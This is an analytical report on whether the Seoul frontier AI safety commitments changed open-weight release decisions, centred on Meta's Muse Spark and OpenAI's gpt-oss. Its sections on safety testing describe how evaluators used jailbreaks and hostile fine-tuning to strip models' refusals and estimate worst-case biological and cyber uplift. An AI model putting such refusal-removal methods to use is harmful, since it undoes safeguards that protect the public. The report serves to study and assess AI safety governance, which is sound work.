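| G42 | Yes | Yes | Biological threats, cyberattacks |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy |
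| NVIDIA | No | No | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, discrimination |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control |

Cohere's framework is largely about harm to its business customers, so it would be a weak basis for withholding a model that could help a stranger make a weapon. NVIDIA's framework includes conditions for halting model development, but METR found none for halting deployment.

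Even the four companies with both elements mostly wrote their frameworks around added safeguards. Amazon promises to "apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold, and G42 says that such a model needs substantially stronger ones. This makes sense for a model on a company's own servers, but few safeguards still work once people can download the weights. If G42 applied its threshold seriously to an open model, it might therefore have to withhold the weights, though it would have to infer this from a general rule.

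The trackers disagree about xAI. In its March 2025 edition, METR found no conditions for halting deployment in xAI's draft, but it found some in the version it examined that December. The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Both could be right, since a company can write that it may halt a deployment without setting up a process for doing so.

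Combining METR's findings with the list of open-weight developers shows how few companies the first link could apply to. Fifteen signatories have published weights:

- Six of them had no framework in December 2025: 01.AI, IBM, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.
- Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA had a framework without capability thresholds.
- Google and OpenAI had thresholds before the summit.
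- G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI first published thresholds after it.

Only the last four clearly have thresholds that came from the Seoul commitments and could have stopped them from publishing weights. Naver is a borderline case, because its framework has conditions for halting deployment and the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by something other than capabilities. Google and OpenAI have revised their frameworks since signing, so the commitments could have influenced the later versions, but both companies had accepted the basic idea before they signed. Of the last four, Meta had the most at stake, because it had built its reputation in AI by releasing Llama openly.

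### Weaker promises to pause

By 2026, some companies had also weakened their strongest commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. The worry is roughly that a developer that pauses alone will fall behind less careful rivals without making anyone safer.

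The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta alongside Anthropic as companies that have weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own as they approach a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the institute's reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The institute wants companies to slow down, so its critical wording is unsurprising, but Anthropic's change is documented. Even earlier, in the version of its framework published around the Seoul deadline, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

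These changes are hard to reconcile with paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, which makes no exception for a company whose competitors keep developing their models. Signing does not seem to have made the promises much harder to withdraw.

The damage is less certain for open weights. A company that no longer promises to pause development can still refuse to publish a model, and it gives up much less by keeping a risky model on its own servers than by not building it. Three of the four companies made their original promises before Seoul, so only Meta retreated from a framework that the summit may have produced. METR's policy director, commenting on Anthropic's change, worried that without sharp thresholds the danger could rise gradually. Release decisions have the same problem, because a company has to stop releasing weights only if it clearly crosses a threshold.

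Meanwhile, the law has become a stronger reason to have a framework. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If a company withholds weights in 2026 because its framework requires it, California and EU law may be part of the reason.

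### Why compliance is not causation

In their study of the White House pledges, Wang and colleagues gave sixteen companies an average score of 17% for protecting unreleased weights, compared with 53% overall. Eleven scored zero on protecting weights, including the Seoul signatories Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta and NVIDIA. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and companies have a decent security reason not to describe their defences in detail. Some of the eleven also hardly develop models of their own.

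Even OpenAI's 83%, the highest score, does not show that the pledge worked, because the method Wang and colleagues used could credit companies for actions they took before pledging. Part of their search used a language model to look for anything relevant that a company had done since the beginning of 2023. The first seven companies pledged in July of that year, and Apple pledged in July 2024. A company could therefore earn points for hiring outside testers in the spring of 2023.

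At the end of 2024, almost eighteen months after Meta's White House pledge, these scores showed no adequate public evidence on weight security for Cohere, Meta or NVIDIA. By March 2025, METR found security measures for weights in all three companies' frameworks. The comparison is rough, because a company can promise security measures without having put them in place, but the timing again suggests that the Seoul deadline led companies to put such promises in writing.

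None of the trackers records whether a threshold changed a release. METR lists and compares the companies' documents, SaferAI scores their wording, and the Midas Project graded them against the text of the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute comes closest, because it asks companies whether they have put their frameworks into practice. In November 2025 it could not tell how far Meta had done so, and by July 2026 it recorded Meta's framework as "substantially implemented". That rating could mean that Meta had stopped a release or only that it had set up the right committees. None of the 37 indicators in the institute's index measures whether a company withheld, delayed or modified a model because of a test result.

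In at least one public case, a threshold affected a release, though not a release of weights. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recounts that when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a capability threshold in its policy. It therefore launched the model with stronger protection against theft of the weights and against users who try to get around its refusals. But Anthropic had adopted that kind of policy eight months before Seoul, and it kept the weights on its own servers, where the added safeguards could work.

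## Meta's decision to keep the Muse Spark weights closed

On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, a language model that people could use through its app and website but could not download. Meta had published the weights of its earlier Llama models. After testing Muse Spark, Meta rated its chemical and biological risk before mitigations as "high", and Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, later cited such risks in explaining why the model had stayed closed. This is the closest publicly known case of a threshold derived from the Seoul commitments stopping a release of weights. But six months later Meta published the weights of a newer version.

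### Meta's first framework

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Seoul deadline. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. For each, Meta described threat scenarios, meaning ways someone could cause a catastrophe with a model's help, such as a small group with little training making a known biological weapon.

A model's risk level depended on how much it would help with a threat scenario. A high-risk model would help significantly but not enough to make the scenario possible, while a critical-risk model would "uniquely enable" it. The framework's instruction was to "Stop" development of a critical-risk model and "Do not release" a high-risk one. Meta could still release a high-risk model after reducing the risk to moderate, but that is hard to do for open weights because few mitigations still work after download.

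The first framework also applied only to models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, so it might not have covered a model that only caught up with Meta's rivals. The Seoul text has a similar gap, though it does cover models that match the most advanced ones.

### The April 2026 rewrite

Meta replaced its first framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026, the day before the Muse Spark launch. A change log at the end of the new document gives the old and new instructions for each level.

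| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

Meta softened the instructions but made the upper risk levels easier for a model to reach. A model now counts as high-risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, and Meta defines that phrase as being a material factor in the outcome. Meta also widened the scope to include any model likely to be more capable than Meta's earlier models in a dangerous area, and any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Muse Spark probably fell under the new definition more clearly than under the old one.

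Many of the revisions Zhu traced went unmentioned, whereas Meta recorded its softer wording in the change log. Meta's launch-day post, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), called the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" but did not mention that "Do not release" had been removed.

Meta removed those words a day before it launched a model it had rated high-risk, which looks bad. But the old rule also allowed a release after mitigation, so the closed launch would probably have gone ahead under either version. The change matters more for what Meta could do with the weights later.

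The new framework is clearer about weights than the Seoul commitments are. It defines deployment to include an "open release" of weights, so Meta's deployment rules also cover models that people can download. It also calls for tougher tests before an open release. Meta assumes that an attacker can only send cleverly worded requests when it tests the mitigations in a closed product. For an open release, it assumes that the attacker can also retrain the model. Meta says it will train the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the most that a user could get out of it, and will repeat its hacking tests after fine-tuning. If Meta later releases the weights of a model that it launched closed, it has to update the model's published risk report.

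For chemical and biological risks, Meta promises not to deploy a high-risk model outside the company without strong evidence that its mitigations withstand attack and reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This is hard to show when attackers can retrain the model. Read literally, the framework still forbids Meta from publishing a high-risk model's weights unless it has a mitigation that keeps working after people download them.

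The framework's numerical example is much easier to satisfy. It uses BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses requests that could help someone develop a biological weapon. Meta would accept a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of the requests, and at least 40% when testers use a typical range of attacks. Meta may demand more in riskier settings. An open model could pass this test easily and then fail it once somebody had removed its refusals, so the result would be of little use in deciding whether to release the weights unless Meta repeated the test after hostile fine-tuning.

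### What Meta tested

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April 2026, twenty days after the launch, although Meta had already mentioned it in its launch-day post. Meta evaluated the model at regular intervals during training and again before the launch.

Meta first measured what Muse Spark could do without its safeguards. Where refusals would have distorted the results, it used a "helpful-only" version that had not gone through the usual safety training. The table compares some of the results, as percentages, with those of OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.4 and two open-weight models: Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta published in April 2025.

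| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical molecular biology | 54.4 | 51.9 | 45.1 | 41.2 |
| Practical virology | 49.7 | 49.5 | 41.6 | 26.1 |
| Work with human pathogens | 55.7 | 63.0 | 53.8 | 44.9 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 87.3 | 77.5 | 79.5 | 64.7 |

Meta reports that Muse Spark scored well above the expert baseline on the first three tests. Its virology score was almost double that of Llama 4 Maverick. The models whose weights Meta had long published were therefore much less capable in this area, which makes it more plausible that safety was part of the reason for a change of policy.

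Knowledge of virology also has many legitimate uses, so Meta worked with Faculty, a British AI company, on 44 further tasks about the steps that usually stop an attacker. The tasks covered making chemical agents, producing and releasing biological ones, and planning an operation. Meta ran them on isolated computers and used a jailbreak, a way of getting round refusals, because even the helpful-only version often declined to answer. The models had no internet access or other tools, so the scores are a lower bound on what they can do.

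Muse Spark scored 66.7 on the chemical tasks, while the strongest of three unnamed open-weight models scored 53.3. The open-weight model did better on the biological tasks, with 56.3 to Muse Spark's 50.0, and both scored 92.0 on the operational ones. A model that anyone could already download was therefore about as capable as Muse Spark on most of the tasks closest to a real attack.

Under a marginal-risk approach, Meta could have used this result to justify publishing the weights. But its framework selects catastrophic outcomes based on whether people could already cause them with existing tools and *without* general-purpose AI, so the existence of another dangerous model doesn't obviously justify releasing a new one.

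Meta concluded that it could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to one or more threat scenarios, and rated the unprotected model as high-risk. It said its tests could no longer provide enough reassurance that the model wouldn't enable an attack, but did not claim to have shown that it would. In the other two areas, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI, Meta rated the risk moderate or lower.

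Meta then added several mitigations. The model refuses dangerous requests, and Meta's systems look for users who keep making them and monitor long-term patterns of use, though this monitoring would not have covered downloaded copies. The deployed system refused 98% of BioTIER requests, above the framework's 80% minimum. Meta rated the residual risk moderate or lower and approved the model for its own products.

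The report assumes closed weights and explains why a closed launch was safe enough, but it does not test the case for publishing the weights. Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because "we assume a threat model of a user without access to model weights". It also postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help well-resourced experts develop new biological weapons until a future deployment required one.

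The omission of fine-tuning tests is limited evidence against the safety explanation, because Meta's framework required them to approve an open release but not to reject one. Meta had already found the model high-risk without safeguards and could expect people to remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy. A safety team could reasonably have ruled out an open release on that basis, but the report doesn't show that anyone did.

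### When Meta gave safety as a reason

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had left open the possibility of closing a model long before Muse Spark. Fortune (2025) cites a 2024 podcast on which he said that open-sourcing might not be safe after a significant change in AI capabilities. This was probably his April interview with Dwarkesh Patel, which came out a month before Meta signed the Seoul commitments. If so, he had already accepted the basic idea of the commitments, though he had given no threshold.

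At the end of July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people. He wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". The Decoder, in *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI*, took this to mean that Meta probably wouldn't release its most advanced models.

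Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the company rebuilt its AI technology over the nine months before the launch, so that work began around July 2025. Zuckerberg was therefore preparing the public for more closed models before Muse Spark could have produced useful test results. His statement was too general to count as a decision about any one model, but it suggests that Meta was already moving away from routinely publishing model weights.

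Two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to "eventually" offer open versions of its new models. Its sources said the company first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and make sure that the models didn't add new levels of safety risk. The press had therefore reported a safety reason before the launch, but only from anonymous sources and alongside a commercial one.

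In its launch-day post about safety, Meta gave no reason for keeping the weights closed, though it said the framework covered both open and closed models. Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

Wang first spoke publicly about Muse Spark in May, in an interview with the technology publication Core Memory, where he reportedly called the model "not suitable for open sourcing". In June he told Bloomberg that it had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", especially biological risk, as quoted in Telecom Live's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy*. He added that other labs were running into the same problem.

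Meta's report supports part of this account. The company tested the model throughout training and switched on chemical and biological safeguards before it tried early versions on a small share of its users. Wang was also well placed to know the reasons, because he and Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk were the main people who decided the model's risk level. But he also had developers to reassure. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch* reported in *Life After Llama* that the closed launch had worried developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama.

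No publicly available internal record links the high rating to the decision to keep the weights closed, and Meta is not known to have set and then dropped a date for publishing the April model's weights. Before the launch, the most specific public indication of timing was the word "eventually". The only baseline for judging whether Meta changed course is its habit of publishing Llama models, and Zuckerberg had already signalled that Meta might stop doing so.

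### Llama 4, Behemoth and money

According to VentureBeat, Llama 4, Meta's previous generation of models, met with mixed reviews in 2025 and eventually led to admissions that Meta had gamed benchmarks. Zuckerberg then reorganized the company's AI work and hired Wang to lead it. This helps explain why people less attached to the Llama strategy were in charge by 2026, but by itself it does little to explain why Meta kept the weights closed, because publishing a strong model would have been one of the easiest ways to win developers back.

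Meta held back the weights of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, without any public finding of danger. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable*, Meta previewed Behemoth in April 2025 as its most powerful model yet and a teacher for its smaller ones. Blaze Media's *The price tag on Mark Zuckerberg's bid for 'superintelligence'* says that Meta scrapped the model and connects the decision with Llama 4's lukewarm reception, but it is an opinion piece and isn't strong evidence of Meta's reasons. Meta had published its first framework two months before the preview, but no public test result or company statement suggests that it scrapped Behemoth because of a threshold in that framework.

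Commercial advantage is a better explanation. Before the launch, Axios' sources mentioned proprietary pieces. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reported that Meta also gave selected customers a private preview of an interface for building their own products on Muse Spark. *Life After Llama* interpreted this as preparation to compete for business customers with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all of which keep their strongest models closed. If Meta had published the weights, other companies could have hosted the model and undercut its prices.

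These commercial reasons were probably enough to keep the weights closed in April, even if Meta's safety staff also objected. The argument would be weaker if Meta had been about to release the weights when it got the biological test results, but no public evidence shows that it was.

Meta's later behaviour fits a commercial strategy too. It launched two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, days before it released the weights of a version of Muse Spark. On one widely used index, Muse Wonder Full scored 56, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. Meta offered the Wonder models only through its own paid interface. A company can make money by selling its best model and giving away the previous one, but a company worried about safety might do the same because it has had longer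 to study the older model.

### The weights Meta published in October 2026

On 10 August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a smaller open-weight model, and promised to open the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within the following few weeks. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports the promise and describes a 6,000-word essay in which Zuckerberg set out Meta's philosophy and distinguished the company from rivals with closed models.

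Zuckerberg was still making that argument in September. In an interview reported in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*, he said some labs were training more advanced models "and then not even releasing them", and that he worried more about a small number of labs controlling something so capable. His complaint was about models that nobody outside a company can use, so it didn't contradict Meta's decision to offer Muse Spark without its weights.

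That month Zuckerberg also said that Meta had delayed a Muse launch over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat. The delay probably didn't concern weights. Meta had just launched a personal AI agent that was also called Muse, and an agent with access to people's email and calendars raises its own security problems. Because it is unclear which release Meta postponed, the delay is not evidence that Meta held back an open model because of a threshold.

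The promised weights came out on 15 October, 66 days after the August announcement. That is a long time for "the next few weeks", but the phrase is too vague to say that the release was late, and Meta did not explain the timing. The model, Muse Spark Open, is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training for use outside Meta's own services, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), which cites the technology site SiliconANGLE. The release did not include the April model.

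In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta writes that open weights "carry their own considerations" and that the model has additional safety training "for that reason". This is direct evidence that Meta modified a release because it was publishing the weights. It is better evidence of an effect on a release than Wang's interviews, because Meta describes a specific change to the published model and ties it to openness.

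The connection with a threshold is less clear. Meta says it evaluated the model under a third framework, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and that the model met the thresholds for release. It put detailed results in the model's documentation and promised a full evaluation report soon, so people could download the weights before the full report was available. Meta does not say in the announcement whether the model would have failed without the extra training, or whether the tests included an attacker who retrains the model.

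Those two details matter because extra safety training is usually easy to remove. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, describes tests in which her team cheaply and easily removed the safeguards from several open-weight models. But she adds that getting information from a model is only a small step towards an attack, since the attacker still has to get materials and then make and release the agent.

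Meta expects users to retrain Muse Spark Open and recommends software for doing so. The model has 816 billion parameters, but Meta has optimized it to run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, which are expensive but which a small organization could easily afford. Under the April framework, Meta could take into account the need for expensive hardware as a barrier to misuse, but that barrier gives less protection as the model becomes easier to run.

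### What the release implies about the threshold

Meta kept its August promise. If it had abandoned the promise and published a test result as the reason, that would have been close to the best public evidence that signing the commitments had an effect. The remaining question is how a newer version of a model that Meta had rated high-risk before mitigations could meet its threshold for open release. The table gives four possible explanations.

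| What may have happened | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| Meta found a mitigation that survives fine-tuning | The threshold delayed the release until Meta had made the weights safer |
| Better tests showed less danger than Meta had feared in April | The threshold may have kept the weights closed as a precaution |
| Meta decided that the weights added little to the risk from rivals' open models | The threshold depends on what competitors publish |
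| Meta relaxed its rule or tested only a model with its refusals intact | The threshold did little to constrain the release |

The first explanation seems least likely. A lasting defence against fine-tuning would be a major technical result, and Meta would have had good reason to advertise it. Its announcement mentions only additional safety training and "strong safeguards". Meta may also have removed hazardous material from the training data, since its April post says that it filters data. But the company doesn't present this as the reason that open release became acceptable.

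It is quite possible that more demanding tests lowered Meta's risk estimate. In April, Meta had said only that it could not rule out a substantial contribution by the model to an attack. Later tests could have included an uplift study, which compares how well people carry out a task with and without the model. If such tests did lower the estimate, the high rating in April was a false alarm, and a temporary delay was a sensible response to it.

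The third explanation has some support from Meta's own results, because the strongest open-weight model in its April tests was already close to Muse Spark. Chinese open-weight models kept improving afterwards. In Meta's October benchmarks, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on one coding test, while Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 85, according to Arab 48. Coding scores don't measure biological risk, but they suggest that Muse Spark Open was not far ahead of models people could already download. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reported that Meta was also trying to catch up with Chinese developers in open-weight AI. By October, Meta had a commercial reason to publish the weights and a stronger model to sell.

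The fourth explanation is hard to dismiss without a full report. Meta was using its third framework within about six months of publishing the second, and a new framework can move a threshold as well as clarify it. Results for the model after hostile fine-tuning would help settle the question. If the biological risk stayed moderate after that attack, either of the first two explanations would fit. If Meta never ran the attack, it released the weights without the kind of test its April framework had called for.

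The October release also weakens Wang's explanation of the closed launch. Telecom Live reported that Meta had found risks it could not safely contain in an open release. If refusal training was the main change, Meta could have added more of it in April. Meta's commercial position had clearly changed by October, because it could now sell access to Muse Wonder. Safety may still have contributed to the delay, but commercial reasons explain both the closed launch and the later release with fewer assumptions.

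Signing played an even smaller part. The Seoul deadline probably led Meta to publish its first thresholds, and those thresholds may have led its staff to test Muse Spark more thoroughly and take the high rating more seriously. But Zuckerberg had probably accepted the idea of withholding a dangerous model before Meta signed, and by April 2026 California law also required Meta to have and follow a framework. At most, signing delayed the first open weights of the Muse Spark line by about six months and led Meta to publish them with some extra safety training.

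## OpenAI's delay of its gpt-oss models

OpenAI announced release dates for gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, and postponed the release twice in the summer of 2025. The second time, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed to run more safety tests. This is the clearest public case of a signatory delaying weights for safety. Meta never set a public date for the weights of its April model, so it can't be shown to have postponed them. But OpenAI had adopted its system of thresholds five months before the Seoul summit, and it concluded that gpt-oss was below the relevant threshold.

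### Two delays with different reasons

On 31 March 2025, Altman promised an open-weight model, and he repeated the promise at the TED conference and before a US Senate committee, according to the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp. OpenAI had reason to hurry because the Chinese developer DeepSeek's open models had recently been very successful, and Fortune (2025) reports that Altman admitted in January that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness.

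OpenAI first planned to publish the weights before the end of June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. On 10 June Altman wrote that people should expect them "later this summer but not June", because the research team "did something unexpected and quite amazing". The announcement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model*, doesn't mention safety, so the June delay is no evidence that a threshold affected the release.

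The second delay came on 11 July. OpenAI had planned to launch its open-weight model the following week, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*, but Altman said it needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not know how long this would take. Gizmodo quoted him explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." Aidan Clark, who led the research, added that "this one can't be deprecated" (retired), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

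OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, the date of Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). This was 18 to 22 days after the launch planned for the week of 14 July. The full delay from the end of June was about five weeks, but only the last three had a safety explanation.

Altman's explanation for the delay is more believable than most company statements about safety. He gave it when he announced the delay, whereas Alexandr Wang first explained Meta's decision a month after the launch. Altman also had to admit that he was missing a release date for the second time, which was embarrassing for a company trying to win back developers. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight rival, the same day as Altman's announcement. OpenAI might therefore also have wanted more time to improve its own model, though there is no public evidence that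 it did.

### The threshold for gpt-oss

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated on 15 April, was in force that summer. It covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, that enables them to create a known biological threat.

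OpenAI may deploy a model rated High only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Few safeguards still work once someone has downloaded the weights, so if gpt-oss had been rated High, OpenAI would probably have had to keep its weights private or find a safeguard that survives retraining.

OpenAI judged gpt-oss by the same thresholds as its closed models but assessed it differently in two ways. It tested what the model could do if a hostile user retrained it, and it gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) attributes the second change to the lack of meaningful ways to intervene after a release.

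On 17 July, six days after the second delay, OpenAI published a safety report on ChatGPT agent, a closed product that it had decided to treat as reaching its High threshold in biology. Wallace and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, thought that decision made it especially important to test gpt-oss in biology too.

### What a hostile user could get from the model

OpenAI released two text-only models. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI ran its main tests on the larger one.

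Since users can train a model's refusals away, Wallace and colleagues trained private versions of gpt-oss that almost never refused and were as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They wanted to estimate the most a skilled attacker could achieve with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They did not do the same for self-improvement, because gpt-oss was far from the High threshold in that area and they doubted that a little more training would change that.

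OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the release, compares the models with human experts on several biology tests. The table shows the results. The expert score on the last test comes from Wallace and colleagues.

| Test | Experts' score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Every model scored below both |
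| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Every model scored below |
| Practical knowledge that rarely appears in print | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Every model scored between the two |
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 40% (average) | Every model scored above |
| Long written answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | The hostile version scored above |

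The hostile version could provide a lot of information but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI considered this an important gap because a novice trying to make a pathogen would often have experiments fail.

OpenAI also compared the hostile version with o3, a closed model that it had already rated below High. Wallace and colleagues found the hostile version one point ahead of o3 on practical knowledge and behind it on their other internal biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the two models scored about the same on average. Since the hostile version roughly matched o3, it was probably below High too, provided OpenAI had rated o3 correctly.

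The cybersecurity results were lower. On professional-level hacking challenges, the hostile version scored three percentage points below o3. Neither it nor any other model OpenAI tried could complete any of five simulated network attacks without help. The extra training made little difference. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. The results were reassuring about gpt-oss but less so about later models, because developers were working hard to remove those weaknesses.

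OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after hostile training. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, but they acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could do. Their training dataset was fairly small, better software tools might have raised the scores, and some results had margins of error of several percentage points.

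### The comparison with rival open models

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would make open models as a group more dangerous in biology. At first it compared the model mainly with a version of DeepSeek's R1. In SecureBio's tests, the hostile version of gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than R1 did with web browsing. OpenAI then added two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which came out during its testing. It found that on most of its biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the hostile version of gpt-oss.

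The comparison was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss, because OpenAI had not given the rival models the same hostile training. With it, they might have scored higher, making gpt-oss look like an even smaller addition. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance the frontier.

Altman did not say which additional tests the July delay was for, but these comparisons give a clue. Kimi K2 came out on the day he announced the delay. According to Wallace and colleagues, SecureBio had finished its analysis, the main outside test of the model's biological abilities, before that release. OpenAI must have compared gpt-oss with the two new models after that day, so at least some of the additional testing measured marginal risk.

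Waiting therefore made the release easier to justify. In early July, OpenAI would have had to defend releasing a model that could be made better at biology than the strongest open model in its comparison. By August, it could point to two newer open models that were about as good. Wallace and colleagues, like Bengio and colleagues, warned that such small additions to risk can accumulate, and they recommended that developers also consider absolute risk.

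### Filtered data and outside reviewers

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. It also trained the models to refuse dangerous requests, but Wallace and colleagues showed that further training could cut refusals to almost zero without reducing capability.

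Halving the biology data seems to have had little effect. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. This doesn't contradict the UK AI Security Institute's more favourable findings about filtering, because halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing its dangerous parts. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of OpenAI's separate filter for hazardous material.

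OpenAI reused that filter from GPT-4o, which it had launched eight days before the companies signed the Seoul commitments, so the filter was not a response to them. OpenAI may have decided later to halve the biology data, but neither the model card nor the paper links that decision to a threshold or a promise.

Three outside reviewers examined OpenAI's method for simulating an attacker: METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They read a draft of the paper, received unpublished details and had an hour to question the researchers. Between them they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that they had marked as highly urgent. As a result it:

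- added a test based on laboratory protocols that were not available online
- updated an outdated virology test
- gave the hostile version more training on finding errors in protocols
- tried stronger software tools in the cybersecurity tests
- explained more clearly what it assumed about attackers with few resources.

These changes improved the tests and the published account, but not the released model. One of the three urgent recommendations that OpenAI rejected was to drop the published-protocol test from its High threshold, because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. gpt-oss had fallen short on this test, so dropping it would have left less evidence for the reassuring verdict, though the model had also missed the expert score on unpublished protocols. OpenAI kept the test, arguing that it gave a unique safety signal, and said that broader changes to its criteria were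 beyond the scope of the release.

OpenAI made the release decision itself and did not ask the reviewers to approve it. It had also written the threshold, run most of the tests and interpreted the results. But it published the results of one test, in which the model was retrained as an attacker might retrain it, along with the weights. When Meta released Muse Spark Open fourteen months later, it had not yet published its full evaluation report.

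### Would OpenAI have waited without signing?

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, five months before it signed the Seoul commitments. That version had four risk levels and allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if its risk after mitigations was medium or lower. This limit is essentially what OpenAI later promised in paragraph IV of the commitments.

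Signing did not give OpenAI its threshold, so the first link between signature and release is missing. The third is also missing, because gpt-oss stayed below the High threshold. Checking the model delayed its release, so a threshold process can evidently affect timing even when the model passes, but OpenAI already had such a process before it signed.

OpenAI had also held back weights long before it had any safety framework. In 2019 it kept the largest version of GPT-2 private for almost nine months, citing the risk of misuse. Altman's reason for waiting in July 2025 was that releasing weights is irreversible, which would have been true even if OpenAI had not signed the Seoul commitments.

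A defender of the commitments could reply that signing made the framework harder to abandon. Companies often drop internal policies, and by July 2025 OpenAI was under much more commercial pressure than in 2023. OpenAI might have let the framework lapse, or skipped the slower tests, if it had not promised governments to set and respect thresholds.

Signing may have helped protect OpenAI's safety framework from being weakened, but the one revision the company made between signing and releasing gpt-oss gives this only mixed support. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presented the April revision as setting stronger requirements for safeguards, and OpenAI kept its thresholds for biology and cybersecurity. But Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate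 people. This change came eleven months after signing and about two weeks after Altman had promised an open model. Dropping the test matters most for open weights, because OpenAI cannot monitor their use. The Seoul text let OpenAI choose which risks to cover and revise its approach, so signing did little to protect that part of the framework.

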